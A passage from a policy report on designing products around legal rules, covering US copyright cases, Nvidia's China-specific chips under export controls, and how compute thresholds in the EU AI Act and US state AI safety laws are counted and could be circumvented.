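| Aereo (2014) | Performance "to the public" | One antenna and one recording per viewer | After Cablevision | Rejected | About 2 years of service |
| Google Books (2015) | Fair use | Short, scattered excerpts | Before | Accepted | No end date |
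| TVEyes (2018) | Fair use | Clips of up to ten minutes | Before | Clips rejected, search unchallenged on appeal | Until the 2018 ruling |
| Internet Archive (2024) | Fair use | One loan for each printed copy | Before | Rejected | 9 years before a lawsuit |
| Anthropic's scans (2025) | Fair use | Buying, scanning and discarding printed books | Before any ruling on such AI training, after Google Books | Accepted by a trial judge | No end date so far |

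*Cox* and *Ross* are missing because neither case turned on a product built to fit a legal line.

The designs that courts accepted all existed before the rulings that approved them. Aereo built its system from a favourable opinion and lost. Grokster and StreamCast, whose software was at least partly a response to an unfavourable opinion, also lost. Three companies are too few to rule out chance, but a plausible explanation is that a company that designs from an opinion usually wants to do something the judges were not considering. The Second Circuit approved Cablevision's recorder for people who already paid for their channels, and Aereo applied the same reasoning to a service that paid the channels nothing.

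Napster (February 2001) and Grokster (June 2005) were decided 4 years and 4 months apart, and Cablevision (August 2008) and Aereo (June 2014) were decided 5 years and 10 months apart. But the companies had a judge's approval of their own products for much less time. Grokster and StreamCast had it for 26 months, from April 2003 to June 2005, and Aereo had it for 23 months, from July 2012 to June 2014.

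The value of that time depended on the technology. Grokster's and StreamCast's programs spread to millions of users and could keep working without the companies. Aereo, which had to supply an antenna for every viewer, had fewer than 80,000 subscribers in ten cities in late 2013, according to *We (Still) Need to Talk About Aereo* (2015), by Giblin and the Columbia law professor Jane Ginsburg.

### Less harm to copyright owners

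One explanation is that judges accept a design if it reduces the harm the law exists to prevent. Google Books fits well, because its limits kept people from reading the books. Aimster, Grokster and Aereo fit too, because their designs did nothing to reduce the harm to copyright owners. Anthropic fits loosely, because many of the books it bought were second-hand and earned authors nothing. The Betamax fits only in that the studios could not show any likely harm.

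A real restriction did not always protect a design in court. The Internet Archive lost even though lending one scan for each printed copy did less damage than lending without a limit. TVEyes and Napster also lost, although TVEyes's ten-minute limit and Napster's last filter were real restrictions.

The amount of harm that remained is a better guide to which designs survived. Google's snippets could not replace a book, but a scan from the Internet Archive could replace a library e-book, and a ten-minute TVEyes clip usually contained everything a client wanted from Fox. Napster's filter still let through some songs that the court had ordered it to block.

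Cablevision is a problem for both versions. Storing a separate recording for each subscriber was no better for the television networks than storing a single shared one. The result is easier to defend if one compares the service with the recorders already in subscribers' homes, because moving the disk to another building probably did the networks little harm. But Judge Walker based his decision on the wording of the Transmit Clause and did not measure harm.

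This explanation therefore works best for fair use, where the law requires judges to consider the market. The definition of a public performance has no such requirement.

### Evidence of intent

Intent decided the Grokster case and hurt Aimster. In the other cases it explains very little:

- Cablevision won although its opponents had engineering specifications that called the recorder a video-on-demand network.
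- Nobody disputed that Aereo had designed its system around a ruling. Two courts accepted the system anyway, and Justice Breyer rejected it because it resembled cable television.
- Anthropic had asked its book buyer to avoid legal and business work as far as possible, and Judge Alsup still approved the scans.

Evidence of intent played no real part in the Betamax, Napster, Google Books or TVEyes rulings. The Internet Archive's slogan about not having to buy a book again didn't help its case, but the court would very likely have ruled against the Archive without it.

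Wanting its users to infringe, which is the basis of inducement, made a company liable in these cases, but wanting to avoid paying for a licence did not. A company that openly designs its product to avoid a licence fee may annoy a judge, as Aereo annoyed Judge Chin, but none of these companies lost for that reason alone.

### An engineering reason for the design

Judges Chin and Posner both asked what a feature was for, apart from its effect on a lawsuit, and found little other purpose in Aereo's antennas and Aimster's encryption, respectively. Giblin and Ginsburg write that Aereo's design looks clumsy and wasteful when judged only as technology, but "logical and even rather elegant" to someone who knows the case law.

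Grokster and StreamCast are clear exceptions. They lost even though their decentralised networks made it cheaper to distribute files, including lawful ones. Cablevision is also an exception, because it won although the only convincing reason for its separate copies was legal.

Google Books is a less obvious exception. It permanently blocked some snippets and pages, which made its search results less useful and had no engineering reason apart from copyright. The court approved of the restriction because it protected authors. A feature added only for legal reasons therefore seems to count against a design mainly when it does nothing for the people the law protects.

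Even with that refinement, the explanation does not fit every case. The Internet Archive's lending limit had a legal purpose and gave publishers some protection, but not enough. The Betamax, Napster, TVEyes and Anthropic's scanning were all designed for ordinary technical reasons, but Napster and TVEyes lost.

### Reading by text or by purpose

Aereo is the closest of these cases to an experiment, because different judges applied different methods to the same system. The Second Circuit followed its earlier reading of the Transmit Clause and accepted the system. It conceded that the clause should perhaps "focus less on the technical details" and more on what a system does, but said its own precedents had held that "technical architecture matters". Justice Breyer, writing for the Supreme Court, looked at what Congress had wanted to do about cable television and rejected the system.

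Grokster's case was similar, although it involved tests that judges had developed rather than the words of a statute. The Ninth Circuit applied the existing tests one element at a time, and the companies won. The Supreme Court then added inducement as a ground for liability, and they lost.

But both sides had textual arguments. Chin's dissent against Aereo relied on the ordinary meaning of the Transmit Clause. Menell (2014), a law professor at Berkeley, found it remarkable that Justice Scalia's dissent in favour of Aereo relied on volitional conduct, a doctrine that does not appear in the Copyright Act and that the Supreme Court had never adopted.

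Comparing services by function could also support Aereo. Post argued that Aereo was the functional equivalent of a rooftop antenna connected to a recorder. He asked why it is unlawful for a company to set up that equipment more efficiently for customers who may do so themselves.

Whether a court follows the law's text or its purpose explains least about the fair use rulings, because fair use has no precise wording for an engineer to satisfy. Google and Anthropic won under that standard, and TVEyes and the Internet Archive lost. That distinction doesn't explain the Betamax ruling either, because the Court borrowed its test from patent law.

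### A combined explanation

None of the four explanations fits all ten designs, but parts of them can be combined. A technical change helps only if the law depends on the fact that it changes. When it does, the design tends to survive if it lets people do something close to what they could already do lawfully, and to fail if it gives them what a licensed competitor sells.

The Betamax recorded programmes that viewers had already received free. Cablevision's service worked like a home recorder, Google Books resembled a catalogue, and Anthropic scanned books it owned. The services that lost were closer substitutes for licensed products. People could use Napster, Aimster or Grokster instead of buying music, Aereo instead of cable, and the Internet Archive instead of a licensed library e-book. TVEyes supplied footage that Fox could have licensed.

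The explanation's weak point is the choice of comparison. Aereo resembled both an antenna and a cable company, and the judges disagreed about which resemblance mattered. An explanation for ten known results is also easy to find, so this one needs checking against other cases.

### Four more services

**Zediva.** In March 2011 Zediva began letting people watch new films by "renting" a DVD and a DVD player that stayed in a data centre in California. The Associated Press (2011) reported that its founders thought they had found a loophole. The Laboratorium's *That Zediva Thing It's So Not Going to Work* (2011), a law blog post from that month, predicted from older cases that the studios would win. The studios sued in April (Mann, 2011, *Judge orders Zediva shutdown*) and had an injunction by August. Walter (2011), in *Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc. v. WTV Systems, Inc*, held that Zediva was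 transmitting films to the public. The Cablevision ruling did not help Zediva, because it used the same disc for one customer after another.

The combined explanation fits Zediva well, since it charged $1.99 a film while most licensed services charged $3.99 to $5.99 for new releases. Even its imitation of a rental shop counted against it, because Zediva told customers that a film was "out of stock" when every copy was in use, and Walter thought this could put people off video on demand in general. The parties settled, and the Central District of California's *Stipulated Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* ended the case.

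**ReDigi.** ReDigi ran a second-hand market for songs bought on iTunes. The first sale doctrine lets the owner of a record resell it but not copy it. ReDigi's software therefore divided a song into blocks of about 4,000 bytes and deleted each block from the seller's computer as it transferred the song, so that the complete file never existed in two places. If the connection failed, the song became unusable and ReDigi bore the loss. Leval (2018), in *Capitol Records, LLC et. al. v. ReDigi Inc., et. al*, accepted that ReDigi had acted in good faith and was pursuing "a goal generally favored by the law of copyright". He ruled against it because storing the song on ReDigi's server made a new copy, regardless of whether the original was deleted.

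ReDigi is a harder case for the combined explanation. The songs resold on ReDigi competed with those on iTunes, but shops selling used CDs also compete with record companies and are lawful. Leval answered that digital files do not wear out, so a used one is as good as new. He read the statute strictly and told ReDigi to take its policy arguments to Congress, which shows that a literal reading does not always favour the designer. He did not decide whether a later version of the system was lawful. *ReDigi and the Path Forward for Digital Exhaustion* argues that his narrow reasoning leaves some room for digital resale.

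VidAngel sold customers a disc and then streamed the film to them without the scenes or language they wanted to avoid. Customers could soon sell the disc back for slightly less than they had paid. The Family Movie Act of 2005 permits this kind of filtering for home viewing, but only from an authorised copy. VidAngel had broken the encryption on its discs and was streaming from copies on its own servers. A trial judge ordered it to stop in December 2016. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. VidAngel, Inc* (2016) reports that the judge thought four studios were likely to win their claims under copyright law and under a separate ban on bypassing digital locks. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2017. The case fits the combined explanation, because customers received a cheap unlicensed stream along with the lawful filtering.

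**Locast** streamed local television stations over the internet from 2018, much as Aereo had, but it was a non-profit. The Copyright Act allows non-profits to retransmit broadcasts if they charge only enough to cover the cost of the service. Locast repeatedly interrupted the programmes of viewers who did not donate. In August 2021 Judge Louis Stanton in New York held that it had lost the exemption because it was using viewers' payments to expand into new cities, and Locast closed within days. Its service competed with cable, as the combined explanation would predict of a losing design, but that was not why it lost. Locast might have survived if it had spent its money differently.

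All four services lost, so these cases cannot show whether the explanation identifies designs that survive. A simple prediction that every unlicensed service would lose would have been right each time. Zediva and VidAngel support the combined explanation, while ReDigi and Locast show that the exact wording can decide a case before the court compares the service with a licensed product.

### Why people design around copyright

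Wu (2003) compares the programmer to a tax lawyer in *When Code Isn't Law*. He argues that people who dislike a law can try to change it or avoid it. Changing it through lobbying or litigation usually requires a group to organise and share the cost, although everyone benefits. Avoiding it requires no organisation and benefits only those who do it. Avoidance is either evasion, which lowers the chance of punishment (as a radar detector does), or avoision.

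Wu thought copyright law was unusually easy to design around. Copyright owners had relied on suing the few businesses that could distribute works on a large scale, and file-sharing software let users distribute works without those businesses. Most people saw little wrong with copying at home. Users could also get music free while other people's purchases paid for new songs. He expected few other laws to have the same weaknesses.

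His theory fits file-sharing better than it fits the television cases. People who downloaded songs were unlikely to be sued, so it hardly mattered to them whether the software was lawful. Aereo and Zediva were businesses with customers and equipment, the kind of target copyright owners were used to suing, so their designs were worthless unless a judge ruled them lawful.

Burk is more sympathetic to designing around the law, and gives an economic reason why companies do it more readily in copyright than in patent law. A company that wants to use a patented invention can negotiate with the patent's owner, and both sides gain if a licence costs less than a redesign. A company that wants to deliver music or films in a new way needs licences from many owners, any of whom may hold out, and who often have money invested in the older technology. Redesign may then be the only way to bring the new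 service to market, though Burk accepts that it is wasteful if existing methods work well enough.

He later extended the argument to other kinds of regulation. Written Description's *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016) summarises two of his examples. Plant breeders have used chemicals or radiation to alter crops in ways that fall outside European limits on genetic modification. Chrysler gave its PT Cruiser a shape that let it count as a light truck under American environmental rules. Burk suggests that regulators could deliberately create some loopholes to reward useful inventions, though he admits that these would be hard to design. He also suggests that regulators could adopt a rule like the one in patent law that catches trivial variations.

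The copyright cases support this idea only modestly. Decentralised file-sharing had other uses, as Netflix's interest in it suggests, but other uses for Aereo's thousands of dime-sized antennas are harder to think of.

### Reading the law so that design does not decide

Giblin and Ginsburg do not want a company's liability to depend on its choice of architecture. They thought both sides in the Aereo case offered dangerous readings of the Transmit Clause. If a court looked only at the audience for each stream, other companies could copy Aereo's method. Ginsburg had already described the Second Circuit's opinion as "four simple and clear steps" to a business that never pays for rights. But if a court counted every transmission of the same work together, a storage company such as Dropbox might be liable for sending customers their own files.

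They would look at who a service offers a work to and whether those people already have a right to it. Under that test, a company performs to the public when it offers strangers a choice of programmes, no matter how many separate copies or streams it uses, but not when it plays back a song its customer owns.

Giblin has also suggested an Australian test, which asks whether the copyright owner would expect payment for reaching that audience. Australia's highest court used it in 1997 to decide that playing music to callers on hold was a broadcast to the public, though each caller listened alone. Giblin accepts that the test is somewhat circular, because the court has to decide whether the owner is entitled to payment in the first place.

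Giblin and Ginsburg also found possible new loopholes in Breyer's opinion. He wrote that a company transmits to the public only if it transmits to "a substantial number of people" outside a family and its friends. If that meant actual viewers, a company could set up many subsidiaries that each serve no more than fifty people. Giblin and Ginsburg doubt that the Court meant this, since it never counted how many people had watched each programme on Aereo.

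Delay is a more realistic loophole. After losing in the Supreme Court, Aereo argued that it could lawfully start streaming a programme ten minutes after the broadcast began. Judge Nathan made it wait until the broadcast ended, but she did not decide whether that was long enough. Giblin and Ginsburg think a service that always started streaming as soon as the broadcast ended might still resemble cable too closely, and that nobody can say what delay would be safe.

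Disregarding a system's technical design works well for Aereo, because the antennas made no difference to what viewers received, but it would work badly as a general principle. The court rightly decided Google's case on its design, because the limits on snippets changed what the public could read.

### Limits of the evidence

These fourteen services are a small sample from one field of law. Copyright owners can sue for themselves and collect large damages without proving a loss, whereas AI safety laws rely mostly on public officials for enforcement. Even within copyright the sample is narrow, with seven cases from the Second Circuit, six from the Ninth and only Aimster from elsewhere. The same few judges also decided several of the cases. Chin ruled on Cablevision, Aereo and Google Books, and Leval wrote the appeal opinions on Google Books and ReDigi.

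Several disputes never reached a full judgment. The main rulings on Napster, Aereo and Zediva concerned preliminary orders, and Anthropic settled before an appeals court could review the decision on its scans. In Cablevision's case, the two sides agreed not to argue secondary liability or fair use, either of which might have changed the result.

A list of lawsuits also leaves out the designs that nobody challenged. The Second Circuit noted in 2013 that many cloud computing companies had built their systems around the Cablevision ruling. Any of those systems that avoided a lawsuit would count as a success, so the court record probably understates how often designing to a ruling works.

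## Nvidia's chips for China: products built to fit export limits

Export controls provide the clearest documented case of a company designing products around an AI-related rule. In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its best chips to China without a licence, and defined those chips by two numerical thresholds. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers chips that fell below one of the thresholds. The government rewrote the rule a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit the new version.

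The rule was meant to protect national security more than to make AI models safe. The preamble to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, mentions nuclear weapons design, military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The bureau set no conditions on how a model should behave. The episode still matters for AI safety laws because the regulator set a numerical limit and Nvidia could choose which side of it a chip fell on.

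### The two limits of October 2022

A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both of these limits:

- **Processing performance of 4,800:** This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992.
- **Interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second:** This is how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips. The connection to its own memory did not count, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022).

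The bureau reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial, so a chip that reached both limits was effectively banned.

In a letter of 26 August 2022, six weeks before the rule, the government told Nvidia that it needed licences for the A100, its coming successor, the H100, and any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both respects. On 7 November, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a new chip for China, the A800, which it said had gone into production in the third quarter. The H800, based on the H100, followed in March 2023.

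| Original chip | Chip for China | Processing performance (limit 4,800) | Interconnect in gigabytes a second (limit 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | A800 | 4,992, unchanged | 600, cut to 400 |
| H100 | H800 | About 15,800, unchanged | 900, cut to 400 |

The H800's processing performance was more than three times the rule's limit. Nvidia could still lawfully sell the chip to China because the rule applied to chips that reached both the processing and interconnect limits, and Nvidia had reduced only the interconnect speed.

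### What the slower connection cost

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips repeatedly exchange results. An exchange that takes one second between H100s at full speed would take 2.25 seconds between H800s. The effect on the whole training run is smaller, because the chips spend most of their time calculating. If exchanges took up a tenth of the time on H100s and nothing else changed, the same run would take 12.5% longer on H800s. Engineers can recover some of the lost time by having the chips calculate while they exchange data. The cut also affected only the links between chips in the same server, which usually holds eight, since servers communicate with each other over a separate network.

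The Chinese company DeepSeek described how it dealt with the slower chips in its technical report on V3, a language model it released in December 2024. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran continuously. Its engineers made several adjustments:

- They scheduled the work so that the chips exchanged data and calculated at the same time.
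- They sent each piece of text to parts of the model on no more than four servers.
- They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data.
- They avoided a common training method that splits single calculations among several chips and needs very fast links.

The third adjustment used about 15% of each chip's processing units. Not all of that was due to the export limit, because the same units also handled traffic between servers, which was slow for everyone. The figures are DeepSeek's own, and its count of chip-hours leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Even so, V3 was competitive with leading American models of the time, so the interconnect limit made training harder but did not prevent it.

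### The October 2023 revision

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the interconnect limit but kept the performance threshold, so a chip now had to stay below that threshold no matter how slow its connections were. The A800 exceeded it by 4%, and the H800 by far more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the bureau had removed the parameter around which Nvidia designed its chips for China. The bureau explained, as quoted by Export Compliance Daily, that chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

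The new rule called the main measure total processing performance. It added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the second measure, a manufacturer could have made small chips that each stayed below 4,800, and a customer could have combined them to match a banned one. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, describes the density threshold as an attempt to pre-empt such workarounds.

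The rule had two tiers for data-centre chips. Exporters needed a licence to send China a chip in the upper tier. For a chip in the lower tier they had to notify the government first, and it could then demand a licence. Nvidia's next product, the H20, had a total processing performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, and it passed all four tests:

| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density | Why the H20 fell outside |
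|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any | Performance too low |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Density too low |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Performance too low, by 32 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Density too low |

The H20 used the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its processing capacity disabled. The chip's size helped keep its performance density low. With the same performance on a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres, the density would have reached 3.2 and the chip would have been in the lower tier.

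Customers lost much more processing performance in this redesign than in the previous one. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing performance, which made it a poor chip for training large models. But the interconnect limit was gone, so Nvidia restored the full interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes a second. It also gave the H20 more and faster memory than the original H100. This made the H20 good at answering users, because a chip doing that work often spends more time reading the model from memory than calculating. The government had based the 2023 limits mainly on what training requires, and Nvidia kept the features that mattered for running a finished model.

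### Raimondo's warning and the time between rules

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo objected to this pattern at a defence conference in California on 2 December 2023, after the press reported Nvidia's plans for the H20. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line in a way that let China do AI, she would "control it the very next day". Nine days later she told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should" sell AI chips to China, as long as they were not the most powerful ones. The statements are compatible, but Nvidia still had to guess whether a chip just under the new limits was acceptable.

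The government did not restrict the H20 until 9 April 2025, 16 months after the warning and under a different president.

| Rule | Compliant chip | From rule to chip | From chip to next restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | A800, public on 7 November 2022 | 1 month | 11 months |
| 7 October 2022 | H800, public on 21 March 2023 | 5½ months | 7 months |
| 17 October 2023 | H20, in press reports on 9 November 2023 | 3 weeks | 17 months |
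| 17 October 2023 | H20, on order from about 1 February 2024 | 3½ months | 14 months |

The one-month figure for the A800 is a little misleading, because counting from the August letter gives about ten weeks. The H20 appears twice because a press report shows only that Nvidia had a design, while an order shows that it had something to sell.

Nvidia was faster than the regulator each time. The regulator was much faster than the courts, because an agency can change a numerical limit without waiting for a lawsuit. The courts took between four and six years to reject the designs that followed the Napster and Cablevision rulings. The regulator still took a year to close the first gap, and in that year Chinese companies could lawfully buy the chips on which DeepSeek later trained V3.

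### Licences and payments in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, another letter to Nvidia required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia had kept or improved these features. The company recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

The administration reversed its policy three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August the administration asked for 15% of the proceeds, but Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that month that the government had not published a regulation to implement this (Fortune, 2025). By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia's data-centre chip sales to China were essentially nil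 in the quarter it reported in November (Fortune, 2025, *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand*).

President Donald Trump then decided to allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Nvidia had not weakened the H200 for China, and its processing performance was nearly seven times the H20's. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 was well within both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The government had fitted the limits to existing chips, so Nvidia did not need to redesign anything.

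Officials now used the numerical limits only to determine which chips they would consider. Each sale then depended on the customer and on security conditions, so the policy had moved from a rule towards a standard. The United States also collected a 25% tariff on the chips when they entered the country on their way from Taiwan to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

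In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was also restricting imports. It approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

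In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, about 2% of the $108 billion in total revenue it had forecast. On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. AsiaOne also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

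#### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese company can also get around export limits by renting chips that stay abroad. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill on the subject, told Congress that controls on physical exports did not cover this remote access. In mid-November 2026 the government issued a rule to close the gap. The rule is meant to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule came more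 than four years after the first chip limits, so renting lasted much longer as a workaround than any of Nvidia's redesigned chips.

Smuggling relies on concealment, so it is not a design-around. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Investigators are looking at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of diverting chips to China. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

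Congress may take some of these decisions away from the administration. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes one bill that would give lawmakers more power over exports of advanced AI chips and another that would make companies track the chips to prevent smuggling. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three such bills to the annual defence bill. The three bills, which Congress had not yet passed, would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

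### Nvidia's defence of its redesigns

Nvidia says it followed the law as written. When it announced the A800, it said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Huang took the same position before the Senate, saying that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully", according to Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026).

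For the A800, H800 and H20 this is a good defence. The bureau had published exact limits, and a company that reads "600 or more" can reasonably conclude that it may sell a chip at 400. Nvidia did not hide what it was doing, and officials could check the specifications. The bureau itself had decided in 2022 to restrict only chips that reached both limits, even though this exempted any chip with a slow enough connection, however much processing power it had.

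The objection is that Nvidia also knew the purpose of the limits. In the 2022 preamble, the bureau said it wanted to restrict China's ability to develop AI for military use, and the H800 left most of that ability intact. Selling it was avoision by the definition used for the copyright cases. The H20 is harder to classify because it was much worse for training. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed both Huang and the government, asking how he had increased Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

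Nvidia's legal risk was also smaller than Aereo's. The Supreme Court decided that Aereo had been infringing all along, whereas each new chip restriction applied only to future exports. Nvidia kept its earnings from the A800 and H800. When the government restricted the H20, Nvidia lost inventory and future sales but faced no penalty for the chips it had already delivered.

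## AI safety laws: where a technical change can alter a developer's duties

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra safety duties. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the duties apply above a set amount called a compute threshold. Developers have some control over how much training compute they use, as Nvidia did over the chip specifications it designed around legal limits. A developer could train a model below the threshold and make up the lost ability in a way that the law doesn't count. Researchers have described several such ways, but there is little evidence so far that any developer has used them to escape these laws.

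### The thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act has a strict class for general-purpose models, such as large language models, that pose "systemic risk". The provider, meaning the company that puts such a model on the EU market, must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, gives three ways for a model to enter this class:

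- **Compute:** The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can try to rebut the presumption.
- **Capability:** A model belongs there if tests show "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models.
- **Designation:** The European Commission, the EU's executive, can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute.

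The EU amended the Act in 2026, postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI. One reason was that technical standards were missing, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amendment did not change the 10^25 figure. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

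California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Anyone who develops such a model must publish a report when releasing it. A developer must also publish and follow a safety framework if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

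Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million, for the fullest duties | More than $500 million |
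| Start date | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

A company cannot avoid the revenue test by changing its technology, and California's test includes affiliates, so moving a model into a subsidiary is unlikely to help. But the test leaves out a well-funded start-up that has trained a very large model and sold little so far.

Governments have disagreed about whether the EU threshold is too low. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP. By April 2026, tens more were expected to do so within months, and the Commission had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A higher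 threshold would impose duties on fewer companies, but a model that is more capable than its training compute suggests could more easily fall below it.

### What counts towards the EU total

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on how its training compute is counted. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that providers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The guidelines do not bind providers or the EU's Court of Justice, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

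| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the provider's own later training | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating training data that stays private, including data the provider discards | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights (learned numerical settings) the new model reuses | Training a "teacher" model whose knowledge the provider transfers to a smaller one |
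| | Training reward models, which score another model's answers during its training |

Some of these exceptions exclude work that improves models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* mentions teacher models and reward models as uses of compute that directly affect capabilities. The Commission seems to have considered a stricter rule for teacher models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says the draft guidelines counted them. The final guidelines exclude the compute used to train them.

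The exception for public data gives providers an odd incentive to publish the text their models generate, because they could then leave the compute used to generate it out of the total. The Commission made the exception because nobody may be able to tell such text from anything else on the internet. Publishing the text would also help competitors, so the workaround is probably unattractive.

A provider's estimate can also be off by up to 30% of the reported figure, as long as it reflects the provider's best judgement. A model reported at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used almost 1.3 × 10^25. The allowance is reasonable because providers often have to estimate the total before training ends, but it makes the threshold less exact than it looks.

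#### Models that another company modifies

A provider cannot restart the count by calling an improved version a new model. The Commission treats everything done by the provider or on its behalf after the main training run starts, including after release, as development of the same model.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is one-third of the compute used to train the original. For example, a company would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold, meant to spare most developers who build on existing models. A company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the company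 also takes on the duties that apply to providers of such models.

The one-third test seems to leave a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold of 10^25. But the first company stayed under that threshold and the second added only 31% of the original compute, so on the numbers alone neither has the duties for systemic risk. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each staying below a third. This resembles Yew and Hadfield-Menell's example of the AI-generated hit song, in which two companies divided the work.

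The gap is narrower in practice because a much lower limit applies if the second company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it. The Commission can also consider whether the modification changed the model significantly, rather than relying only on the one-third figure.

### Four techniques for doing more with less training

The most detailed study of technical workarounds, Pistillo and Villalobos's *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), is older than these guidelines. It analysed four techniques that could produce a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold, and compared them with the EU Act, a now-revoked US executive order, and SB 1047, a vetoed California bill. Some of the gaps it found have since closed.

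#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the second stage of training, usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in the first stage and adapts abilities the model already has. But a developer could stop the first stage below a compute threshold, continue ordinary training in a very large second stage, and call that stage fine-tuning.

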